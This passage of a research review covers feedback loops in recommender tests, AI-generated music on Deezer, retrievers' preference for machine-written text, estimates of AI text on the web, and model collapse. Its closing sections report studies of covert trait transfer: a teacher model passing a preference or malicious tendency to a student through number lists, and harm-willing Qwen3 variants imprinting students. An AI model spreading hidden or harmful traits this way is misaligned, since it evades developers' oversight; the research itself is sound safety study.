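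They also propose a check that fits how companies already launch products. The company gradually gives the apparent winner more of the traffic, and if overall performance falls, the test probably picked the wrong version. If the platform in the example plays 10,000 songs a day, E gives the new song 250 random plays a day with half the traffic, but only 5 with 1%. At 1%, a good song with an unlucky start would take 50 times as long to recover.

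Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 rounds, in a set-up inspired by Chaney and colleagues' work. They compared a recommender that knew everyone's tastes, one that picked at random, and two that relied on similarities between items or between users. Sharing data between versions biased most of the comparisons. The worst ones overstated how often users took up a version's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The error was often largest when few users had that version, which suggests that it was benefiting from the other version's exploration.

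### Ways to keep the two versions apart

A simple model in the same paper helps to compare the remedies. Let γ₀ and γ₁ be how useful the old and new versions' data are for training, and assume that each version's data help both versions equally. Let w be the average strength of the connection between users, meaning how much one user's data affect what the others see. If each user gets either version with equal probability, the test overstates the benefit of the new version by about

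$$w(\gamma_0 - \gamma_1)$$

The new version looks too good if the old one produces the more useful data.

The most direct remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. In this model, that halves the error. Some error remains because each version learns from half as much data as it would have after launch, and the version with more useful data loses more. Another remedy is to give the same version to whole groups of similar users, such as countries. The remaining error is proportional to the share of connections that cross between groups, so grouping beats separate training if that share is below one half. However, grouping makes the test less precise, because a test on 50 countries has far fewer independent units than a test on millions of people.

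A company can also split the items, so that each version's users see only half the catalogue. In the main simulated comparison, this reduced the bias most and grouping reduced it least, though the order of the methods varied with the pair of recommenders and with how sharply users' tastes fell into groups. Splitting the catalogue introduces another error if one version benefits more than the other from having many items.

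### Evidence from live systems

Brennan and colleagues also analysed a test on a large commercial recommender with millions of users. Some countries got a new version that boosted recently published content, while others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old version, engagement with recent content rose more in those whose viewing overlapped more with that of the countries that got the new one. This is what should happen if the shared system used data from the countries with the new version to learn which new items were good.

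However, the company did not assign the overlap at random, and the researchers say their analysis is not fully rigorous. For example, creators whose new videos did well in treated countries may have published more videos, and these would also have reached countries with similar tastes even if each version had trained only on its own data.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the bias directly at Dable, a company that buys advertising space in automatic auctions. A model there chooses an ad and a bid price, and the log gains a training example only if the bid wins. When two versions of the model share a log, one can therefore distort the other's training data by choosing different ads or by winning auctions that the other would have lost. The paper's filter keeps an example from the other version only if the version being trained would have made a similar choice.

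The researchers first ran a reference model on all the traffic for two days, so that it learned only from its own results. For the next two days, the reference model shared the traffic with the older model, so the log mixed results from both. They then ran the reference model alongside four models with different training data for three days.

| Training data | Cost per click | Clicks per ad shown |
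|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 | 1.19% |
| Whole mixed log | 9.73 | 3.13% |
| Own part of the log only | 10.74 | 2.58% |
| Log filtered by price | 20.02 | 1.97% |
| Log filtered by price and ad | 24.94 | 0.79% |

The goal is to match the reference, so a lower cost is not a success. The filtered models came closer than the model trained on the whole log. But the model trained only on its own part of the log was nearly as far off as the whole-log model, even though it had no examples from the other version, so something else must explain much of the gap, such as less data or training on different days than the reference. The test also covered only one advertiser, and the 95% intervals for the reference (13.33 to 32.16) and the whole-log model (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

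A new version can also look worse in a test than it is. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that several changes at the gaming platform Roblox had larger benefits after launch than in testing. A new thumbnail design, for example, showed no significant benefit in tests but did have a benefit after launch, perhaps because creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Companies tend to launch changes whose test results were inflated by chance, so benefits should shrink after launch rather than grow. But Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and they chose the cases as illustrations.

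The country test supports the basic mechanism in the older simulations, that what one group of people sees can change what a system later recommends to others. It did not test whether people's tastes become more alike or whether hits crowd out everything else, though the shared data did spread new content. Testing the long-run predictions would take months and require groups of users whose recommenders never share data.

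### Separate platforms with the same users

Rival platforms have users in common, even though they keep separate logs. If a video app teaches its users to swipe away after two seconds, a second app will record shorter viewing times for the same videos. This is concept shift for the second app's model, unless its inputs identify who uses the first app.

The clearest measurement comes from the music-streaming service Deezer. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). If Deezer uses those playlists to infer tastes, some of its data comes from activity on other services.

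The figure is a poor measure of how much AI music people had. If playlists held 500 tracks each and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, one AI track in about 600 would be enough to produce it. The figure also doesn't show how the tracks got there. Another service's recommender may have suggested them, or people may have found them through search or friends.

The rest of the evidence is mostly theoretical. Li and colleagues describe a model by Aridor and colleagues in which two recommenders compete for users. Each user goes to whichever recommender offers the better item, and only that recommender receives the user's data. Trying an uncertain item risks losing both the user and the data, so competition discourages exploration and leaves users worse off. Recommenders that share a log have a different reason to explore too little, since each can wait for the other to try uncertain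 items.

If a rival changed its recommender in one country on a known date, a platform could measure the effect by comparing how its own users' behaviour changed there and in similar countries where the rival changed nothing. A larger change among people who use both services would be good evidence of cross-system shift.

### AI-generated music in the catalogue

Generative systems add to the items that recommenders choose from. In July 2026, fully AI-generated tracks passed half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

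Deezer also found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone faked plays to collect royalties. If that share still holds, real listening to AI tracks is about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

The shares of uploads and listening differ partly because they measure different things. Each track counts once as an upload, however few people play it, and new tracks compete for listeners with decades of older music. A fairer comparison would count the plays of AI and human-made tracks uploaded in the same week. Fraud also raises the number of uploads, because fake plays are harder to notice when they are spread over many tracks.

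Deezer also removes the AI tracks it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. The low share of streams therefore does not show that listeners reject AI music when they come across it. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human-made one. AI tracks might get a much higher share of streams on a service that recommended them like any others.

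Without such a policy, AI uploads could change a recommender's data even if few people liked them. If a service gave every new track 100 trial plays to learn who enjoys it, 90,000 AI tracks a day would use up 9 million plays a day. Fake plays would also mislead a model about what people like. Deezer excludes fake plays from royalty payments, but to avoid misleading the model, a service also has to exclude them from its training data.

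With filtering, a human-made track that the detector wrongly flags gets no recommendations and probably few plays. The track then looks unpopular in the log, and nothing in the log shows the mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-made tracks, and people uploaded about as many of these as AI-generated ones, this would happen to about 900 tracks a day. Belfiore reports that Deezer also plans to delete tracks that nobody has played for several months, which could include some of the wrongly flagged ones.

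### Search models that rank machine-written text higher

Many search engines use a neural retriever, a model that turns a query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested such models on human-written passages mixed with versions that a large language model (LLM) had rewritten without changing the meaning. The retrievers tended to rank the rewritten versions higher, an effect now known as "source bias".

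Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a retriever called ANCE ranked the relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and its rewritten version first for 24.7%. The difference was smaller over the top five results, so the human version often ranked only slightly lower. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no such uniform pattern in older search methods that match words.

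Researchers disagree about why neural retrievers favor text written by language models. *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, 2024), a workshop paper, suggests that this text has a more focused meaning, which makes it easier to match to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. In its tests on passages generated with similar meaning but different amounts of randomness, retrievers tended to give the more predictable ones higher scores.

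Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by checking whether a retriever gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable to it. It did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and one retriever did so only 42% of the time. The two results are compatible if reducing randomness also changes other features of a text and the retriever responds to those.

Training explains more of the preference for human or machine text. The final stage of a retriever's training usually uses collections such as MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested a retriever called Contriever before and after several kinds of training. The table shows how much more often it ranked the human-written version of a passage first than the machine-written version, as a percentage of the average of the two rates. A negative number means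 it ranked the machine-written version first more often.

| Contriever's final training | SciFact | NQ320K (general questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human-written version of the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine-written version of the same dataset | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a wider test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though not always significantly. The other eight had mixed results. Huang and colleagues suggest that the five learned a shortcut. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection,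 and machine-written text shares both traits. But fluency, which they measured by perplexity, accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, so the shortcut must rely mostly on other features.

In both papers' results, training on MS MARCO pulls most retrievers to a moderate preference for machine-written text, whichever kind of text they favoured before. Both papers say that this training consistently moves retrievers towards machine-written text, but in three of Xion and Nejdl's eight comparisons the bias moved the other way, because the untrained model had favoured machine-written text even more strongly. Huang and colleagues' results include similar cases. Some of Xion and Nejdl's trained models were also poor at search. One put a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact queries before training and for fewer than 10% afterwards.

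The last row of the table suggests how a loop could form. If a search engine ranks machine-written pages higher, they get more clicks, and a retriever trained on those clicks may rank such pages even higher. None of these experiments used a live search engine, where links, a page's age and a site's reputation may also affect the ranking. They also compared texts with the same meaning, but a real machine-written page may be better or worse than its human-written competitors.

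The bias may also differ when a language model reads the search results and writes an answer. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* tested three language models that had to cite their sources, and found that they could favour sources labelled as human-written. But the models were responding to the label, and pages on the open web rarely carry a reliable one.

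## How much web text language models have written

A developer that trains a language model on recent web text is training it partly on the output of competitors' models. How much this changes the training data depends on how much machine-written text is on the web and how much of that text ends up in the training set.

### From web page to training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives counts for each step. The developers started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive whose crawler regularly saves pages from the public web. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Machine-written text enters the data at this point because the crawler saves whatever a site serves.

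Software then extracts the main text from each page's code. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that models trained on text from two dedicated tools had average benchmark scores at least 2.5 points higher than models trained on the text files that Common Crawl supplies. Extraction often loses the publication date, and a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists four well-known pipelines that do not extract such metadata. A developer using one of them cannot pick out the pages published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The developer could limit itself to snapshots from before then, but would lose everything people have written since.

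The next step removes pages that look useless. Olmo 3's rules target spam, repetition, excess symbols, non-English text, and pages that are too short or too long. They cut the pool by about 85%, to 38.8 billion documents. Such rules catch crude machine text. Some websites trap AI crawlers in linked pages of scrambled sentences, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the filters behind one public dataset kept only 3% of these pages. Text from a modern chatbot is fluent, so it should pass much more easily. Olmo 3's developers describe no step that checks whether a person or a model wrote a page. Most pipelines for Common Crawl have a similar design, according to *FLUX* (2026), so a page that gets through one will probably get through others.

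Removing duplicates cut the pool again, to 9.7 billion documents. If a company posts the same chatbot-written article on 100 sites, only one copy survives this step, but 100 reworded versions might all survive. Among nearly identical pages, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a version that a chatbot has lightly edited can replace the human original.

Finally, a classifier rates each page's quality, and the developers choose how much text of each topic and quality level to use, repeating some of the best. The examples of good text used to train Olmo 3's classifier included chatbot conversations and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection that *Gaperon* (2025) describes as synthetic instructions. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia raises its score from another such classifier. Quality filters may therefore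 favour machine-written text, much as some search models do. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web pages, about one for every 80 documents in the original snapshots, which supplied 76% of the training text.

### A quarter of pages on the public web

The most thorough estimate of AI text on the web is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the archive's pages. In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of these pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

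AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which has about 900 sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which is largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers contributed 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, only slightly more than their share of all pages, which is about 71%.

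The share also varied by language and type of site. Pages only in English had a share of 32.8%, compared with 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer that draws heavily on university and government sites will therefore collect less AI text than one that samples the web evenly.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. If a share p of pages contain AI text, the share that the detector flags is

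$$f = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 26% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.26 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.24}{0.88} \approx 27\%$$

Out of 1,000 pages, about 273 contain AI text. The detector flags about 245 of those and about 15 of the 727 human pages, for a total of 260, or 26%. If it caught only 72% of the pages with AI text and its false positive rate stayed the same, flagging 26% of pages would imply that 34% contain AI text.

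Detectors' error rates are hard to measure. Visokay and colleagues treated almost every flag on a page crawled before 2022 as a false alarm, because few people published machine-written text then. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, which supports this assumption. On that assumption, their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. When they tested it on text known to be machine-written, it caught 72% of the fully generated text in one large English collection, but only 36% of the text in other languages.

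The study then fits a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together, and lets the error rates differ between kinds of page. It also uses a second detector, Binoculars, on pages that contain English.

The model's 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow because it doesn't account for the chance that the model's main assumptions are wrong. When a detector flags more pages than it used to, either AI text has become more common or the detector has started to flag more human text. The data can't fully separate the two. The main model lets the detector's error rates change once, after 2021. Variations on it gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, but a version with constant error rates gave 27.7%. A small pilot that let the false alarm rate change gradually gave estimates from 9% to 22%.

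In recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and according to the model it is close to uninformative on real web pages. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector. The rise in AI text is much more certain, because a version of the model with no growth fits the data far worse.

### Why other studies report 10%, 35% and 50%

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector but estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

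Pew Research Center did not correct for text that the detector missed, and it included pages with little text. According to its methodology, it used a cutoff at which the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues write that the same detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English pages if they included the short ones. Pew's figure of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. The different cutoffs may explain the remaining gap.

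Pew's figure rises from 10% for all pages to 35% for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Many of the pages in the first group are too old for a chatbot to have written. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at about 35%, for English pages new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because they measured new pages month by month, while Pew's 35% covers nearly four years of pages, including those from early 2023, when AI text was still rare.

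The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that AI was the main author of 49.6% of new English articles in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. The study covers only articles and lists, not pages such as shop listings and company home pages.

| Source | Pages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited, corrected for error | 23.6% |
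| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | Generated or edited, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or edited, uncorrected | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted, uncorrected | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI, average of three detectors | 49.9% |

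The share of AI text among all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, and half of the new pages contain AI text. If 11% of all pages contain AI text at the start, 18.8% do after one year and 25% after two. Growth in this example slows from 7.8 percentage points in the first year to 6.2 in the second, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth had nearly doubled. If both studies are right, something else must have added to the growth. AI may have spread to the kinds of page that Graphite leaves out, or owners may have used it to edit their old pages.

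A count of AI-written web pages may include pages that a chatbot only polished as well as pages it wrote entirely. What the count includes depends partly on the detector. On texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. The difference between edited and generated pages matters to developers because an edited page may still contain facts that only its human author knew.

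Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone. They found no significant evidence that factual accuracy fell as AI text spread, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest decline.

### How much reaches training sets

The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after Olmo 3's last snapshot. Most of Olmo 3's 104 snapshots are from before ChatGPT, so the share in its whole pool was probably lower. Training data from 2026 snapshots would contain more AI text. The share of words may be higher than the share of pages, because AI text appears in about 30% of pages with at least 300 words and only about 16% of shorter ones.

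These figures describe the text before filtering. The model-written share could be higher or lower afterwards, depending on whether the quality classifier scores chatbot prose highly. Because Olmo 3's developers released their training mix, researchers could measure the change by running a detector on samples from before and after each filtering step. Testing the detector on pages crawled before 2022 would show how often it mislabels human writing at each stage.

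*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. The company still found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that its own model may have learned from them indirectly. This is direct evidence of cross-system shift between two developers, but it does not show how large the shift was.

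Some developers add machine-written text on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a dataset that combines Common Crawl pages with synthetic text meant to raise the dataset's quality. Its pipeline also exempts pages that its classifiers rate highly from the usual filtering rules, because those rules had removed about 18% of the high-quality text. Developers who add synthetic text still don't know how much machine-written text was already in the crawl.

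Nobody can tell from the public web how much of the strongest closed models' training data is machine-written. The developers of these models may use private crawls, licensed books and their own filters, any of which could make the share very different from Common Crawl's.

### Text that people are paid to write

Developers also pay people to write example answers and judge models' answers, and these people can use chatbots to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, about 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste,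 cut the share by about half.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found a similar rate in surveys. In their paper, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of the people they recruited through an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true figure could be higher, since some may not have wanted to admit it.

People can easily use a chatbot to write summaries and open-ended answers, but they have less reason to use one when they only have to click on the better of two answers. These studies also did not cover AI companies' contractors, who may be experts working under closer supervision.

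## What happens when language models learn from each other's output

Research on this question began with a single model trained on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on text from their previous versions, and the models got steadily worse, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025). This is called model collapse, which here means growing error in generative models trained repeatedly on generated data.

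Rare material tends to disappear first. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of missing it. A new model that learns only from that sample will never write the word, and neither will any later model that learns only from the new model's output.

Errors also build up in what remains. Suppose a model estimates a single number by averaging n real data points, with an expected squared error of v. It then generates n new points around its estimate, and the next model averages only those. Each round of retraining adds another v to the expected squared error, which reaches 100v after 99 rounds.

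Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the error stays bounded if developers add generated data to their real data instead of replacing it. In the example, if the developer keeps every earlier batch, the new batch in round t is only 1/(t + 1) of the data and adds only v/(t + 1)² to the error. The total approaches

$$v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

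### Models that share what they write

Because web text includes other companies' output, Vu and colleagues studied a scheme in which each developer trains on its own private data, on real public data that everyone has, and on new text generated by all the models together. The weights are

$$(1-\alpha)\beta \;\text{(private)}, \qquad (1-\alpha)(1-\beta) \;\text{(public)}, \qquad \alpha \;\text{(generated)}$$

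If α and β are both 0.5, a quarter of the data is private, a quarter is public and half is generated. (The paper's prose describes β differently, but its formulas and its experiment use these weights.)

Vu and colleagues analysed the scheme for linear regression, and the example in which each model estimates one number shows the main effects. In this example, three developers each have n private data points and no public data. Each new model averages its developer's private data, with weight 1 − α, and the points that all three models generated, with weight α. In the long run, the differences between the models' average estimates are 1 − α times what they would be without sharing, so they halve at α = 0.5.

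Sharing also changes the models' accuracy. Without it, each model has an error of v. With it, if each model generates n points per round, the long-run error is about 0.61v at α = 0.5, but 1.76v at α = 0.9 and 17v at α = 0.99. A moderate amount of generated data helps because it carries information from the other developers' private data. With too much generated data, the noise from each round builds up faster than the real data can correct it. Vu and colleagues found the same pattern in their more general model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a model with no data on some feature can learn it correctly from the others.

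They then tried the scheme on three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned one copy on science exam questions, one on grade-school maths problems and one on grade-school science questions. For 15 generations, each model trained on 12,500 examples in the chosen proportions, with a collection of books as the public data.

Without generated data, the models did poorly on one another's tasks. In one comparison, a model with no private data for a task had a loss of about 3 on it, while the model trained on that task had a loss of about 2. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7. When half the data was generated, the first model's loss fell to about 2. The models improved on tasks for which they had no private data, and their performance became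 more alike.

The set-up made this transfer easy. Each model generated text by completing prompts from its own private dataset, so the shared text closely matched the tasks in the tests. A rival model's output on the web would rarely match so well. The models were also tiny, with 350 million parameters, while the largest current models probably have trillions. Finally, two models with equal losses on a task can still make different mistakes.

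### Whether differences between models slow collapse

A model that has forgotten something can relearn it from another model that has not. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this slows collapse. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models of about 125 million parameters each. Each model then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models again for the next round of training.

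The single model did best at first but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved, and the group of four had the best average over ten rounds. Having several models still helped when the researchers replaced 10% of the generated text with original text in each round.

Part of the benefit may come from training each model on less text, rather than from the models' differences. In a group of 16, each model trains on only a sixteenth of the text in each round, so it changes less, which could slow the decay by itself. The protection could also fade if sharing text makes the models alike, as in the experiment by Vu and colleagues. The protection had not faded after 20 rounds, the longest run, and the number of models that worked best was still rising.

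*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes evidence that deployed models already give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, an effect called the "Artificial Hivemind". Learning from one another's output could cause this, but so could learning from the same human text. Vu and colleagues found that early models in the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi families had overlapping training data, much of it from Common Crawl. A developer could separate the two causes by training the same model with and without other models' output and checking whether that output makes its answers more like theirs.

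### Which models collapse

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out what happens when each model learns from only some of the others. They compare a model's error after t rounds, $r_t$, with the error $r_t^*$ that the same training method would have reached on the same amount of real data. A model collapses if this ratio has no upper limit:

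$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{r_t}{r_t^*} = \infty$$

This standard is hard to meet. In the one-number example, a developer that keeps every old batch never has an error above 1.64v. But 100 batches of real data would have given an error of 0.01v, so the developer's ratio after 100 batches is already above 160.

Wu and colleagues draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. A stable source has no incoming arrows. It can be human-written text, or a model that trained once on real data and never updates again. They proved, under assumptions discussed below, that learning models collapse if no chain of arrows leads to them from a stable source, and that every model that learns from these models, directly or through others, collapses too. The remaining models do not collapse.

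The paper illustrates this with six models.

| Model | Learns from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (stable source) | Never changes |
| 2 | Nothing (stable source) | Never changes |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | No collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapse |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapse |
| 6 | Model 3 | No collapse |

Model 5 collapses even though it learns from a stable source. Model 6 trains only on another model's output but does not collapse. The one-number example shows why. Let models 1 and 2 stand for human data, and let every learning model use n data points per round. Model 4 adds v to its squared error each round, so after 100 rounds its squared error is 101v. If model 5 takes half its data from model 4, it inherits half of model 4's deviation from the truth, and so a quarter of its squared error. Model 5's own squared error after 100 rounds is 26v and still rising, because the human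 data dilute the error from model 4 but do not stop it growing.

Model 3 learns from human data every round, so its error stays at v. Model 6 adds one more layer of noise, but its error stays at 2v because its teacher's errors do not build up.

The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not how soon it matters. If model 4 supplied only 1% of model 5's data, model 5's error after 100 rounds would be 1.01v. Model 5 would still count as a collapsing model, but its error would take thousands of rounds to grow noticeably.

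A small change in who learns from whom can also make models collapse. In another of the paper's examples, the top model of five never updates, and the other four learn from it or from one another. In simulations, the models' error ratios stayed below 5. Wu and colleagues then let the top model learn from the second one, which had learned only from the top model. These two now had no source except each other, and all five models collapsed, with the largest error ratio passing 80 within 50 rounds.

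If every developer keeps some human data in every round, each model has a direct arrow from a stable source, and none of them collapses, however much they learn from one another. That is reassuring, but the error can still be large. If a model trains on its own output plus a share h of human data, its error ratio levels off at

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-h)^2}$$

This is about 5 when 10% of the data is human and about 50 when 1% is.

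### What the graph theorem assumes

The guarantee requires every arrow to represent at least some fixed share of the receiving model's data in every round. It therefore no longer holds if the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. This can happen even if developers never delete a human-written page, because machine-written text can grow faster. In the last example, if the human share in round t were 1/t, the error would grow without limit, at about a third of the rate for a model with no human data.

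The theorem also assumes limits on how fast datasets grow. The version for linear regression requires the largest dataset to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and the more general version requires dataset sizes to stay within a fixed ratio of one another. Developers have often enlarged their training sets much faster than that. Growth limits the absolute error. If model 4's dataset doubled every round, each round would add half as much error as the one before, and the total would never reach 2v. But with each round, the model would fall further behind one trained on the same amount of real data.

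Wu and colleagues also assume that each model always learns from the same other models, that all the models try to learn the same thing, and that the output they receive from each other is a random sample. People who publish chatbot text choose what to post and often edit it, which could remove errors or add new ones. The proofs cover methods such as linear and logistic regression. In experiments, image generators trained on handwritten digits and small photographs behaved much as the theorem would predict, but the paper has no experiments on language models.

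### Models that name the wrong maker

Models can also pick up traits from one another that have little to do with accuracy, such as which company they say made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies used prompts designed to draw out such information or mistakes, so the errors may be rarer in ordinary use.

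When a model names a rival company as its developer, this suggests that the rival's output was in its training data, but doesn't show how it got there. The developer may have trained on the rival's answers deliberately or collected them from the web by accident. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that appeared to say OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek denied copying and blamed a common dataset that contained links to OpenAI's developer pages. A model might also name OpenAI because human writing about chatbots often mentions that company.

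### Hidden traits in generated data

Traits can also pass between models through text that does not mention those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The same method can pass on a tendency to give malicious answers.

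Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that Cloud and colleagues did not see traits pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests why, using small networks that recognise digits. A student could learn from its teacher's hidden signals only while the teacher's weights stayed close to the starting point the two networks shared. When larger training steps moved the teacher further away, the student's accuracy fell from about 50% to chance, though the teacher still got about 95% of digits right. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found some transfer between different language models, but much less than within one model.

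Even within one model, Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves 50% of the time when the system prompt matched the one in training, but only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. A developer that trains a model from scratch on web text uses neither LoRA nor its rival's base model, so these experiments give it little reason to worry about hidden signals in lists of numbers.

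Ordinary answers seem to pass on more of a model's traits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harming people to achieve its goals and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and maths questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained students with different base models on these answers and tested the students on scenarios in which meeting a business goal risked harming someone.

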